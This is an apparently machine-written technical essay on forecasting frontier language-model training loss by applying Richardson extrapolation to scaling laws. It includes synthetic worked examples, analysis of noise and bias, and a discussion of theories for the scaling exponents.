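# Extrapolating frontier training loss from small runs with Richardson's method: the power-law error expansion and where it fails

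## What is being extrapolated, and Richardson's idea

Before training a large language model, developers usually train a series of much smaller ones. They measure each small model's training loss, which is its average error in predicting the next piece of text. They then fit a curve to these losses and extend it to predict the large model's loss. The curve is called a scaling law, and it gives loss as a function of model size, amount of training text or computation.

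Numerical analysts have worked on a similar problem for more than a century. They compute a quantity several times at whatever accuracy is practical, then combine the results so that the largest part of the error cancels. The technique is named after Lewis Fry Richardson, the British mathematician and physicist who proposed it in 1911. Writing a loss forecast in Richardson's terms makes its assumptions explicit and makes it possible to calculate how much the forecast magnifies errors in the small runs.

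### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it assigned probability p to the actual next token, the error at that position is −ln p, measured in nats. A probability of one in ten gives an error of 2.30 nats, and one in two gives 0.69. The loss, or cross-entropy, is the average error over many tokens. Some publications instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2.30 nats is a perplexity of 10. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats the two measures as equivalent in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and treats predicting text and compressing it as the same task.

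Developers can measure loss on the training text or on held-out text, which is kept out of training. The two losses stay close when a run passes over its data only once, because each batch is new to the model when its loss is measured. They can drift apart when text repeats or when the held-out text comes from another source. The losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 are held-out losses, measured for 13 models on a fixed dataset from the company's own codebase (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Loss also depends on the test text and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so losses are hard to compare across model families, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A scaling law needs the same tokenizer and test text at every scale.

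The standard measures of a training run's size are N, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model); D, the number of tokens processed in training; and C, the compute, counted in arithmetic operations, or FLOPs. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter for the model to make its prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, so C ≈ 6ND. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, replace the factor of 6 with a general constant because its value depends on how one counts operations. With the usual factor of 6, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs.

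Developers forecast mostly because large runs are expensive. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas calls small experiments essential before a long and costly run of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. He says a developer wants to be sure of the algorithm before spending the compute. The same article gives the example of xAI's Grok 4, which had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller competitors. Some observers suspect that it lacked the competitors' algorithmic improvements.

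In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Kaplan is more reserved about the newer idea of using loss to set limits. Pachocki has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only once their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior has reached an agreed milestone. A laboratory bound by such a limit would want to predict a run's final loss before starting it.

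A scaling forecast concerns one recipe as it is scaled up. A recipe is the fixed set of rules for architecture, data, optimizer and other settings at each scale. The curves that OpenAI and Anthropic have published are not scaling laws in this sense, because they plot loss against time, and successive models differ in data, architecture and training method as well as in compute. Cotra and Denain found that log-perplexity on OpenAI's test set fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Small runs of the older recipes could not have predicted any part of that acceleration that came from better recipes.

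### Two standard formulas

The simpler formula uses compute alone:

L(C) = E + K·C^(−a)

E is the loss floor, the value the formula approaches at unlimited scale. It is above zero because no model can predict text perfectly. L − E is the reducible loss. K sets its size, and the positive exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−a). If a were 0.15, for example, ten times the compute would remove 29% of the reducible loss, and halving it would take about a hundred times the compute. Researchers disagree about the true exponents and about whether they can be derived from theory.

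Leaving out the floor makes the fitted exponent too small. On a log-log plot, the total loss falls with a slope equal to a times the reducible share of the loss. If 0.8 nats of a 2.5-nat loss are reducible, the apparent exponent is about a third of the true one. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that in practice the omission can easily understate exponents by more than a factor of two. Even with a floor, the formula is a description of data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it a local empirical model, because different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

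The second formula separates the model from its data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Many researchers call this formula the Chinchilla law, after a 2022 DeepMind model. The term A/N^α is the loss added by having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by having too few tokens. The first term is larger for a small model with plenty of data, so more text helps little, while the second is larger for a large model with little data.

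A developer with a fixed compute budget has to divide it between the two. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss, and along that path the second formula turns into the first. To see this, replace D by C/(6N) and look for the N at which the loss stops falling. Setting the derivative to zero gives

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

so the two penalties keep a constant ratio at every budget. Combining this condition with C = 6ND gives the best model size and the best number of tokens:

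N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

Putting these back into the formula, N^(−α) and D^(−β) both shrink as C to the power −αβ/(α+β). The two penalties therefore merge into a single term:

L = E + K·C^(−a), with a = αβ/(α+β) and K = 6^a·(A·G^(−α) + B·G^β)

Equivalently, 1/a = 1/α + 1/β, so the exponent a is always smaller than both α and β. If α and β are both 0.3, a is 0.15.

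The reduction holds only on the compute-optimal path. If a developer keeps the model size fixed and adds tokens, the loss levels off at E + A/N^α, above the floor E. If the developer keeps the number of tokens per parameter fixed, the two penalties shrink as C^(−α/2) and C^(−β/2), which are the same power only when α equals β. A curve in compute alone is therefore meaningful only if the small runs and the large run follow the same rule for dividing the budget.

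The algebra also assumes that the two penalties are independent. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that formulas with this assumption misjudge the loss when data are very scarce or when a model trains on far more tokens than its size would suggest. Adding one exponent to couple N and D reduced their percentage errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3. These errors matter less near a balanced split, but they are a reason to treat the single power of C as an approximation.

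### Richardson's method on a small example

Richardson's 1911 paper dealt with differential equations, including those for the stresses in a masonry dam. Solving such equations by hand meant replacing a continuous object with a grid of points, so the answer depended on the grid spacing, or step size, h. A finer grid gave a better answer but took more work. Jbilou (2026) recounts in *A Survey of Scalar and Vector Extrapolation* that Richardson assumed the result at step size h equals the exact answer plus a series of terms in powers of h, and combined results at different step sizes so that the leading terms cancelled. Christiaan Huygens had already used a form of the idea to calculate π in the 17th century.

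The trapezoid rule, for example, estimates the area under a curve by cutting it into strips and treating the top of each strip as a straight line. For the curve 1/x between x = 1 and x = 2, the exact area is ln 2, or 0.6931. One strip of width 1 gives 0.7500, which is too high by 0.0569. Two strips of width 1/2 give 0.7083, which is too high by 0.0152. Halving the strip width h cuts the error to roughly a quarter, as expected when the leading error is proportional to h².

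Richardson's step is to use that knowledge. Write T(h) for the estimate at step size h and I for the exact area:

T(h) = I + c·h² + smaller terms

T(h/2) = I + c·h²/4 + smaller terms

Nobody needs to know c. Multiplying the second line by 4 and subtracting the first removes the h² term and leaves 3I, so that

I ≈ (4·fine − coarse)/3 = (4 × 0.7083 − 0.7500)/3 = 0.6944

The error is now 0.0013, less than a tenth of the error in the better of the two inputs. The plain trapezoid rule would need about seven strips to do as well. The leading remaining error is proportional to h⁴, since the trapezoid rule's error contains only even powers of h for smooth curves. The 4 in the formula is 2², where the exponent is the method's order, the leading power of h in its error. A method of a different order would need different weights.

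### From step size to compute

Substituting h = 1/C into the first scaling law gives L = E + K·h^a, which has the same form as the trapezoid expansion cut off after its leading error term. Each term in one equation therefore corresponds to a term in the other.

| Trapezoid rule | Loss forecast |
|---|---|
| Step size h | 1/C |
| Estimate T(h) | Loss of a run with compute C |
| Exact area I | Loss floor E |
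| Leading error c·h² | Reducible loss K·C^(−a) |
| Order of the method, 2 | Exponent a |
| Halving the step | Doubling the compute |

The last two rows show most of the practical difficulty. Halving the step of the trapezoid rule removes about three quarters of the error, but with a = 0.15, doubling the compute removes only a tenth of the reducible loss. Two neighboring runs therefore differ very little, and any noise in them strongly affects the extrapolation.

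No published study appears to apply Richardson's successive eliminations to language-model losses, and the correspondence between the two rests on their shared algebra. The closest work, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), predicts the log of the loss as a weighted sum of the measured log losses and traces how an error at one scale affects the forecast. It gets its weights by fitting a straight line on a log-log plot, without a loss floor, whereas Richardson's method chooses weights that cancel selected error terms.

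A numerical analyst usually derives the order of a method from theory before computing anything. For example, the trapezoid rule is proved to have order 2 for smooth curves. A loss forecaster, however, often has to estimate the exponent a from the same noisy runs used for the forecast. Zhao and Ren note that uncertainty in the exponent harms the forecast more the further the target is from the pilot runs.

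The analyst also wants the limit, the answer at a step size of zero, whereas the forecaster wants the loss at one finite budget, where much of the error remains. With a = 0.15, a run with a thousand times the compute of the largest pilot keeps about 35% of that pilot's reducible loss. Even an accurate estimate of the floor would therefore be some way below the loss that the developer needs to know.

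The method carries over only if three conditions hold. The forecaster must know the exponents or have good estimates of them. The error must follow a smooth expansion in powers of scale, so that cancelling the largest term leaves only smaller ones. And the expansion fitted to the small runs must still describe the large one, with no change of regime before the target. For the trapezoid rule and a smooth curve, calculus guarantees the first two conditions, and a small enough step ensures the third. Loss forecasts have no comparable guarantee. Zhao and Ren limit an exponent's validity to the family of models and the range of scales that produced it.

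### How far away the frontier is

How hard the last condition is to meet depends on how far the loss must be extrapolated. In the most recent figure for a leading model, the New York Times put the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 operations, as reported by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The research institute Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs, and estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

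Not every leading model is that large. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, stated in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each used less than 10^26 FLOPs, many of them far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that this figure includes training after pretraining, and a reply there points out that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models. The C in a loss formula covers only pretraining, so totals that include later training somewhat overstate how far the loss must be extrapolated.

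Published scaling studies typically use models with between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. A run with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens, toward the upper end of that range, takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOPs. The extrapolation ratio, the compute of the target divided by that of the largest run in the fit, is about 17,000 for a target of 10^26 FLOPs and 170,000 for one of 10^27. The larger target takes more than 8 million times the compute of the 1-billion-parameter run described earlier. A laboratory can lower the ratio by running larger pilots, but these quickly become expensive. The largest pilot would need about 29 billion parameters and 580 billion tokens, at 20 tokens per parameter, to bring the ratio for a 10^27 target down to 10,000.

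## Cancelling the leading error term when the exponent is known

Suppose for now that the loss follows L(C) = E + K·C^(−a) exactly, the recipe does not change, and the forecaster knows a. Two small runs then determine the loss at every other scale, and the only error comes from noise in the two measurements.

### Two runs and a target

A developer trains one model with compute C and another with r times as much, and measures losses L1 and L2:

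L1 = E + K·C^(−a)

L2 = E + K·C^(−a)·r^(−a)

Multiplying the second line by r^a makes the two error terms equal, and subtracting the first line removes them. What remains is (r^a − 1)·E, so

E = (r^a·L2 − L1)/(r^a − 1)

This is the trapezoid calculation with r^a in place of 4. In 1927 Richardson published a version for any two step sizes, with the power fixed at 2. Brezinski's *Some pioneers of extrapolation methods* reproduces it. The power need not be a whole number. *The Richardson Extrapolation Process with a Harmonic Sequence of Collocation Points* (Sidi, 2000) defines the method for any known exponents. Fractional exponents arise in ordinary numerical integration when the curve behaves like a fractional power at an endpoint.

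The developer wants the loss at a finite budget, s times the compute of the larger run. The reducible loss there is (L2 − E)·s^(−a), so scaling up from the larger run removes a fraction 1 − s^(−a) of its reducible loss. The floor formula gives L2 − E = (L1 − L2)/(r^a − 1). Putting the two together,

forecast = L2 − g·(L1 − L2), with g = (1 − s^(−a))/(r^a − 1)

The forecaster multiplies the drop in loss between the two runs by g and subtracts the result from the larger run's loss. The constant K cancels. As the target scale grows without limit, s^(−a) goes to zero and the forecast approaches the floor.

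A synthetic example, with invented constants, shows the sizes involved:

L = 1.80 + 1.20·(C/10^19)^(−1/6)

The exponent of one sixth comes from *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026), which proposes it for compute-optimal training. The other constants are of a realistic size. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests fitting methods on a formula in N and D that, along its compute-optimal path, gives a floor of 1.69 and a reducible loss of about 1.20 at 10^19 FLOPs.

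The synthetic formula gives losses of 3.0000, 2.6176 and 2.3570 at 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOPs. We treat the last two as the measured runs. The drop between them is 0.2606, r is 10 and r^a is 1.468. Dividing the drop by r^a − 1 = 0.468 gives the larger run's reducible loss, 0.557, and subtracting that from 2.357 recovers the floor of 1.80. For a target of 10^26 FLOPs, s is 100,000, s^(−a) is 0.147 and g is 1.824. The forecast is 2.3570 − 1.824 × 0.2606 = 1.882, which matches the formula's value at 10^26 FLOPs.

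The fourth decimal affects the forecast, which becomes 1.881 when both losses are rounded to three decimals. Rounding changed the smaller run's loss by less than 0.0005, and the formula nearly doubled that error.

### Noise amplification

Collecting terms turns the forecast into a weighted sum of the two losses:

forecast = (1 + g)·L2 − g·L1

In the example the weights are 2.82 and −1.82. They sum to 1, so an error that shifts both losses equally shifts the forecast by the same amount and no more. Independent errors behave differently. The variance of a weighted sum is the sum of each squared weight times the variance of its measurement, as *Hybrid physical/logical zero-noise extrapolation with limited logical executions* (2026) sets out for Richardson's method in quantum computing. If both losses have the same standard deviation σ, the forecast has standard deviation

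σ·√((1 + g)² + g²)

The noise amplification is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. It is 3.4 for the forecast at 10^26 and 3.8 for the floor. The trapezoid rule's weights, 4/3 and −1/3, amplify noise by a factor of only 1.4.

Numerical analysts, who usually worry about rounding errors, use a more pessimistic measure, the sum of the weights' absolute values. Sidi (2010), in *Survey of numerical stability issues in convergence acceleration*, derives this sum as a bound on how far input errors can move the result. It is 4.6 for the forecast and 5.3 for the floor, and applies when the two errors have opposite signs, so that their effects add up.

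Much of the work on random errors comes from quantum computing, where physicists run a circuit at several deliberately raised noise levels and extrapolate to the noiseless result. Scavino Alfaro (2026), in *A finite-shot mean-squared-error boundary for Richardson zero-noise extrapolation*, proves that the extrapolated estimate has a higher variance than the same number of measurements at a single setting, provided the measurements are independent and their variance is no lower at the raised levels. This is because weights that sum to 1 and cancel a positive error term cannot all be positive, so their absolute values must sum to more than 1.

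How much this matters depends on σ. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports five training runs of a 50-million-parameter model on 6 billion tokens, each with a different random seed for the initial parameters and data order. The held-out losses had a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats, almost none of it due to the limited size of the test set. Five runs give only a rough estimate, and each used about 2 × 10^18 FLOPs, less than the runs in the example. However, Czech and colleagues examined six sets of real scaling runs and found no strong evidence that noise varies with compute, so it is reasonable to use this figure for the example.

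With σ at 0.0027, the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.009 nats, or half a percent of the predicted loss. Only 0.082 nats of reducible loss remain at 10^26 FLOPs, however, and one standard deviation is about as much as the loss would fall if the target's compute were doubled.

### What wider spacing buys

The amplification is large because r^a − 1, the denominator of g, is small. For small a, it is close to a·ln r. The denominator is 3 when the trapezoid rule's step is halved, but only about 0.12 when compute is doubled and the exponent is one sixth. With that exponent, one run would need 4,096 times the compute of the other for the denominator to reach 3.

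The table keeps the larger run at 10^21 FLOPs and the target at 10^26, and makes the smaller run progressively smaller.

| Smaller run (FLOPs) | Ratio r | g | Amplification, forecast | Amplification, floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^20 | 2 | 6.97 | 10.6 | 12.3 |
| 10^20 | 10 | 1.82 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 10^19 | 100 | 0.74 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 10^18 | 1,000 | 0.39 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Wider spacing between the runs reduces the noise and takes less compute, because the smaller run uses less. The distance to the target affects the noise much less. With runs a factor of ten apart, the amplification is 2.9 for a target a thousand times larger than the second run, and it never exceeds 3.8 at any distance. This holds only because the exponent is known. An error in the exponent would add more error to the forecast the further away the target is.

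Repeating runs with new seeds also helps. Scavino Alfaro notes that the best split of a fixed number of measurements gives each setting a share proportional to its absolute weight times its standard deviation. Because training runs use different amounts of compute, each share must also be divided by the square root of the compute per run. For runs at 10^20 and 10^21 FLOPs, this gives about two small runs for every large one. A second copy of the small run adds 9% to the compute and lowers the amplification from 3.4 to 3.1.

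The disadvantage of wide spacing is that very small runs may not follow the single-term formula. Suppose the true loss has a second term, 0.01·(C/10^21)^(−1/3), that the forecaster ignores. It adds 0.010 nats at 10^21 FLOPs, 0.022 at 10^20, 0.046 at 10^19 and 0.100 at 10^18. The two-run forecast is then too low by 0.011 nats when the runs' compute differs by a factor of 10, by 0.017 for a factor of 100 and by 0.026 for a factor of 1,000.

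The choice of spacing has to balance this systematic error, or bias, against the noise. The usual combined measure is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the squared bias plus the variance. With σ at 0.0027, it is 0.030 for a spacing factor of two, 0.014 for ten, 0.018 for a hundred and 0.026 for a thousand. A factor of ten is therefore the best of the four, although it has more than twice the noise of the widest spacing. A smaller second term would favor wider spacing.

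### Removing further terms

If the forecaster also knows the second exponent, they can use a third run to cancel the second term. Richardson's 1927 paper described this for the h² and h⁴ terms. According to Brezinski, Werner Romberg was the first to apply the elimination repeatedly to the trapezoid rule, in 1955.

For runs whose compute rises by the same factor r each time, Sidi gives a recursion due to Bulirsch and Stoer. Number the runs from the smallest, j = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let A_n(j) be the estimate of the floor that starts from run j and has n terms removed:

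A_0(j) = loss of run j

A_n(j) = (A_(n−1)(j+1) − c_n·A_(n−1)(j))/(1 − c_n), with c_n = r^(−a_n)

Here a_n is the exponent of the nth term. The first step is the two-run floor formula with top and bottom divided by r^a. Each further step treats two neighboring estimates as if they were measured losses and cancels the largest term left in them. Applied to the synthetic losses with the second term included, and exponents of 1/6 and 1/3, it gives:

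| Compute (FLOPs) | Loss | One term removed | Two terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 3.0464 | | |
| 10^20 | 2.6391 | 1.7684 | |
| 10^21 | 2.3670 | 1.7853 | 1.8000 |

Both entries in the third column are too low because they still contain the second error term. The last step removes that term and recovers the floor exactly.

The table estimates the floor. For a finite target, the forecaster instead looks for weights that sum to 1 and reproduce each error term at the target's compute C_T:

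w_0·C_0^(−a_k) + w_1·C_1^(−a_k) + … = C_T^(−a_k), for every term k

For a target of 10^26 FLOPs, the weights on the three runs, from largest to smallest, are 4.91, −5.33 and 1.42. The noise amplification rises from 3.4 to 7.4 for the predicted loss at the target and from 3.8 to 9.1 for the floor. It would be higher still if the two exponents were nearly equal. In the trapezoid rule, a second elimination raises it only from 1.4 to 1.5, so numerical analysts can repeat the procedure freely.

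In the example, the second elimination increases the expected squared error. It removes a bias of 0.011 nats but raises the standard deviation from 0.009 to 0.020. Scavino Alfaro analyzes the same trade-off in quantum computing, where extrapolation helps if the squared bias it removes is larger than the variance it adds. By that test, removing the second term would help only if σ were below 0.0017, which would require averaging three seeds at every scale.

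Simulations of quantum circuits show the same pattern. In *Digital zero noise extrapolation for quantum error mitigation*, Giurgica-Tiron, Hindy and colleagues (2020) simulated 20 circuits at four noise levels and compared several ways of extrapolating to zero noise. In one set of tests, the average error was 29.9% without extrapolation, 14.6% with a straight line, 6.4% with a quadratic and 17.6% with Richardson's method, which fits a cubic through all four points. They also showed that for equally spaced noise levels, the variance of Richardson's estimate grows exponentially with the number of points. It is 5 times that of a single measurement with two points, 69 times with four and 12,869 times with eight.

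Even rounding errors can ruin an extrapolation. In his 2010 survey, Sidi applies a related method to the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … in standard 16-digit arithmetic. The relative error falls to about 10^(−11) at the twelfth order of extrapolation, then rises to 12% by the thirtieth. Using more digits can reduce rounding error, but a training loss with a noise of 0.0027 nats is accurate to only about three digits, and a developer can improve on that only by doing more runs.

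Whether the table converges as larger runs are added also depends on the spacing of the runs. Brezinski credits the condition for the trapezoid rule to Pierre-Jean Laurent, who showed in 1963 that repeated elimination converges to the exact integral if each step is at most a fixed fraction, below 1, of the previous one. Jbilou states a more general condition, that the ratio between successive points must stay outside some interval around 1. Otherwise, the method fails for at least some convergent sequences.

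Each run must use more compute than the previous one by at least a fixed factor. Runs at 1, 10 and 100 units meet this condition, but runs at 1, 2, 3 and 4 units do not, because the ratio between neighbors approaches 1 as the series continues. Sidi proves that with the second kind of spacing, the weights grow without limit as the runs get larger. The estimates may still converge in exact arithmetic, but any noise in the inputs eventually makes them unreliable. All these results concern an endless series of ever larger runs, so they give a developer with five pilot runs a reason to space them by a constant factor but don't guarantee accuracy.

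### Fitting many runs at once

Developers normally fit a curve to many runs instead of solving for two. When the exponent is known, this is also a weighted sum of losses. Define x = C^(−a) for each run. The scaling law becomes L = E + K·x, a straight line whose intercept is the floor, and least squares finds the line with the smallest total squared error. For m runs and a target at x_T, its forecast is

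forecast = Σ w_i·L_i, with w_i = 1/m + (x_T − x̄)(x_i − x̄)/S

where x̄ is the average of the x_i and S is the sum of (x_i − x̄)². The weights sum to 1 and depend on the compute of the runs and the target but not on the measured losses. With two runs, the line passes through both points and the weights reduce to 1 + g and −g. Richardson's formula is therefore the two-run case of least squares. Giurgica-Tiron and colleagues describe the same relation for longer expansions: Richardson's method is the fit that has as many coefficients as data points, so that it passes through every one of them, noise included.

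The noise amplification of the least-squares forecast is

√(1/m + (x_T − x̄)²/S)

If the errors are independent and have equal variance, no other unbiased weighted sum has lower variance. Given an estimate of σ, a developer can calculate the noise from a planned set of pilot runs before training any of them.

A straight-line fit to all three synthetic runs has weights of 1.45, 0.48 and −0.94, from the largest run to the smallest, and an amplification of 1.8. The runs at 10^19 and 10^21 alone gave 1.9, so the middle run lowers the amplification only slightly. Its main use would be to check whether the points lie on a line, or to help estimate the exponent if theory did not supply it.

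The next table compares three ways of forecasting the loss at 10^26 FLOPs when the true loss includes the second term and σ is 0.0027. Errors are in nats.

| Method | Amplification | Noise | Bias | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two largest runs, one term removed | 3.4 | 0.009 | −0.011 | 0.014 |
| Three runs, straight-line fit | 1.8 | 0.005 | −0.019 | 0.019 |
| Three runs, two terms removed | 7.4 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.020 |

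The straight-line fit has the least noise but the most bias, because it relies on the smallest run, where the ignored term is largest. If that term were half as large, the fit would do about as well as the two-run formula. *Practical Error Suppression and Mitigation for Reliable Quantum Computing* (2026) recommends fits with fewer terms than data points for most real experiments, because they are much more stable despite some bias. The example supports using such a fit rather than removing the second term, but it also shows that adding a very small run to the fit can make the forecast worse.

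The same reasoning applies to the formula in N and D. Czech and colleagues point out that E, A and B enter it linearly once α and β are fixed. They try different pairs of exponents, solve a linear least-squares problem for E, A and B at each pair, and keep the pair that fits best. For any one pair, the forecast is again a weighted sum of the measured losses, as long as their requirement that E, A and B not be negative doesn't affect the solution. The original Chinchilla fit instead compares logarithms of losses and gives outliers less influence, so its weights depend on the data.

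## Whether theory supplies the exponents

The synthetic example assumed a compute exponent of one sixth. Every weight in Richardson's formula depends on that number, and nobody has proved that it holds for language models. Some theorists argue that general features of the architecture fix the exponents. Others derive them from statistics of the training text, in which case changing the data could change the exponents. Fits to real runs do not settle the question, and the exponents they give differ enough to change a frontier forecast by several times its noise.

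### Three mechanisms that would fix the exponents

Liu and Gore divide the reducible loss into three parts, due to limited training, limited width and limited depth:

L = E + c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

Here m is the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token internally), ℓ is its depth (the number of layers), and τ is training time. Liu and Gore measure τ as the sum of the learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters. On this view, data and architecture can change the coefficients but not the exponents. They present this as a hypothesis that needs more testing. Both also co-wrote the three papers that propose the mechanisms, so those papers provide less independent support than three papers from separate groups would.

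The exponent of 1/3 comes from the softmax, the function at the end of a language model that turns a list of scores into probabilities. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, trained a one-layer network to copy the output of a fixed network of the same kind. When the correct distribution is peaked, with most of the probability on one token, the copy has to spread its scores far apart. Let z be the standard deviation of the scores. Errors remain mainly where the two highest scores are close together, and the share of such cases falls as 1/z. The loss above its minimum is therefore about c/z, and its slope is about c/z². Training increases z at a rate proportional to that slope:

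dz/dτ ∝ 1/z², so z ∝ τ^(1/3) and the loss ∝ τ^(−1/3)

This derivation does not use the content of the text, and the exponent stayed the same when the researchers gave their artificial data a power-law structure. However, the derivation holds only while z is large but still well below its target. For a realistic vocabulary, they put the lower boundary at about 4.55 and the target for natural language at 6.87 or more. If the target is near 6.87, the window is narrow, so the argument depends heavily on how real models behave. In the open Pythia models, z grew with an exponent near 1/3, then stopped growing while the loss kept falling at the predicted rate. The researchers attribute the later decline in loss to changes in the direction of the parameters, which their solvable model does not cover.

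The width exponent comes from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their vectors overlap. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained small networks to compress and recover lists of features. The squared overlap between two random unit vectors in m dimensions averages 1/m, and this overlap made the loss proportional to 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies.

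Even in these small networks, the exponent can differ from 1. Under weak superposition, a network represents only the most common features, and its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the rest. If the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to i^(−q), with q above 1, the width exponent is about q − 1. Under strong superposition, the exponent rises above 1 if the frequencies fall steeply enough. The case for a fixed exponent therefore requires that language models be in strong superposition and that their feature frequencies do not fall too steeply. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports the supporting measurement, a fitted width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for open models. It adds that the evidence on interference covers only the layer that produces the scores and does not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

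For depth, the proposed mechanism is averaging. If many layers make similar corrections with independent errors, the variance of their average falls as 1/ℓ, and so does the loss. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) tracked each token's internal representation through a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers each changed the representation by a similar small amount. Successive changes had little correlation, which counts against the alternative that the layers trace out a smooth path. In small networks that did learn a smooth path, the depth exponent rose to about 3 with enough training. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) points out that the earlier paper did not explain why the layers are similar. It also cites a theory of simplified, linear attention in which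 the depth exponent depends on the data.

The loss terms for width and depth combine into a single term for model size. A model has about 12m²ℓ parameters, and for a fixed N the loss is lowest when m/ℓ equals c_m/(2c_ℓ). Width and depth then both grow as N^(1/3), so their terms shrink as N^(−1/3). If the model sees each token once and the learning rate and batch size stay constant, τ is proportional to D. This gives the Chinchilla law with α = β = 1/3, and the compute exponent a is 1/6 because 1/a = 1/α + 1/β = 3 + 3. Developers often use larger batches for longer runs, which makes D grow somewhat faster than τ and would put the data exponent slightly below 1/3. Liu and Gore expect good tuning to keep the difference small.

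### Fits to Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer

Liu and Gore tested the formula on three families of models. For Pythia, they measured the held-out loss of eight models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at 13 points during training. They left out the first one or two points, fixed the time exponent at 1/3 and estimated the level at which each model's loss would settle. They then fitted the width and depth terms to those levels, excluding the two smallest models, which left six values for three coefficients. They call the Pythia evidence on width and depth less conclusive.

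The Chinchilla data cover more shapes and sizes. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered these training losses from the colors of points in a published chart. Liu and Gore excluded 10 of the 245 runs, those with the fewest tokens. They also excluded the 80 highest of the 404 held-out losses in Farseer, a published grid of runs. They justify both exclusions by arguing that the formula applies only after enough training.

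| Runs used | Scale variable | Fixed exponent | Exponent when free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, four models | Training time | 1/3 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla, 235 runs | Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| Chinchilla, 235 runs | Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Chinchilla, 235 runs | Tokens | 1/3 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer, 324 runs | Parameters | 1/3 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer, 324 runs | Tokens | 1/3 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

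Liu and Gore call the free exponents broadly consistent with the fixed ones. The agreement is good for tokens but weaker for the other exponents. The Chinchilla width exponent is about two standard errors below 1, and the Farseer parameter exponent is about three standard errors below 1/3. The depth estimate is too uncertain to be much of a test. Width and depth can't be separated in Farseer because its models keep the two in a constant ratio.

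The fitted exponents also depend on which runs are included. In the earlier depth paper, Liu and colleagues fitted the same formula to about 200 of the Chinchilla points and got 0.98 for width, 1.2 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for tokens. The token exponent in the later fit is 0.04 higher, four times the stated standard error. To decide how many runs to drop, Liu and Gore tried several cutoffs and kept the one with the smallest average standard error in the fixed-exponent fit. Dropping runs that disagree with a formula also shrinks its standard errors, so this rule could favor data that suit the hypothesis.

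Liu and Gore's test of the compute exponent is weaker than it looks, because they located the compute-optimal losses with a curve that already assumed exponents of 1/3. They did this at seven compute budgets for Chinchilla and 18 for Farseer. With the compute exponent held at 1/6, the curve fitted to those losses explains 99.95% of their variance for Chinchilla and 99.5% for Farseer.

### Exponents that depend on the data

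According to Liu and Gore, the main alternative is that power laws in the loss come from power laws in the data. If some features or skills are much more common than others, and a model learns the common ones first, the loss falls at a rate set by how quickly the frequencies decline. Many versions of this theory use linear models trained on squared error, and their connection to real language models is uncertain. Power laws in the data also may not be necessary, since *On the origin of neural scaling laws* found power-law losses on synthetic data that lacked them.

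*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) was an early attempt to relate the exponent to geometry. It assumes that a network maps its data onto a d-dimensional surface and uses its parameters to divide that surface into small regions. With N regions, each has a width proportional to N^(−1/d). If the network approximates the target with a linear function in each region, its error is proportional to the width squared. The loss depends on the square of the error, so it falls as N^(−4/d).

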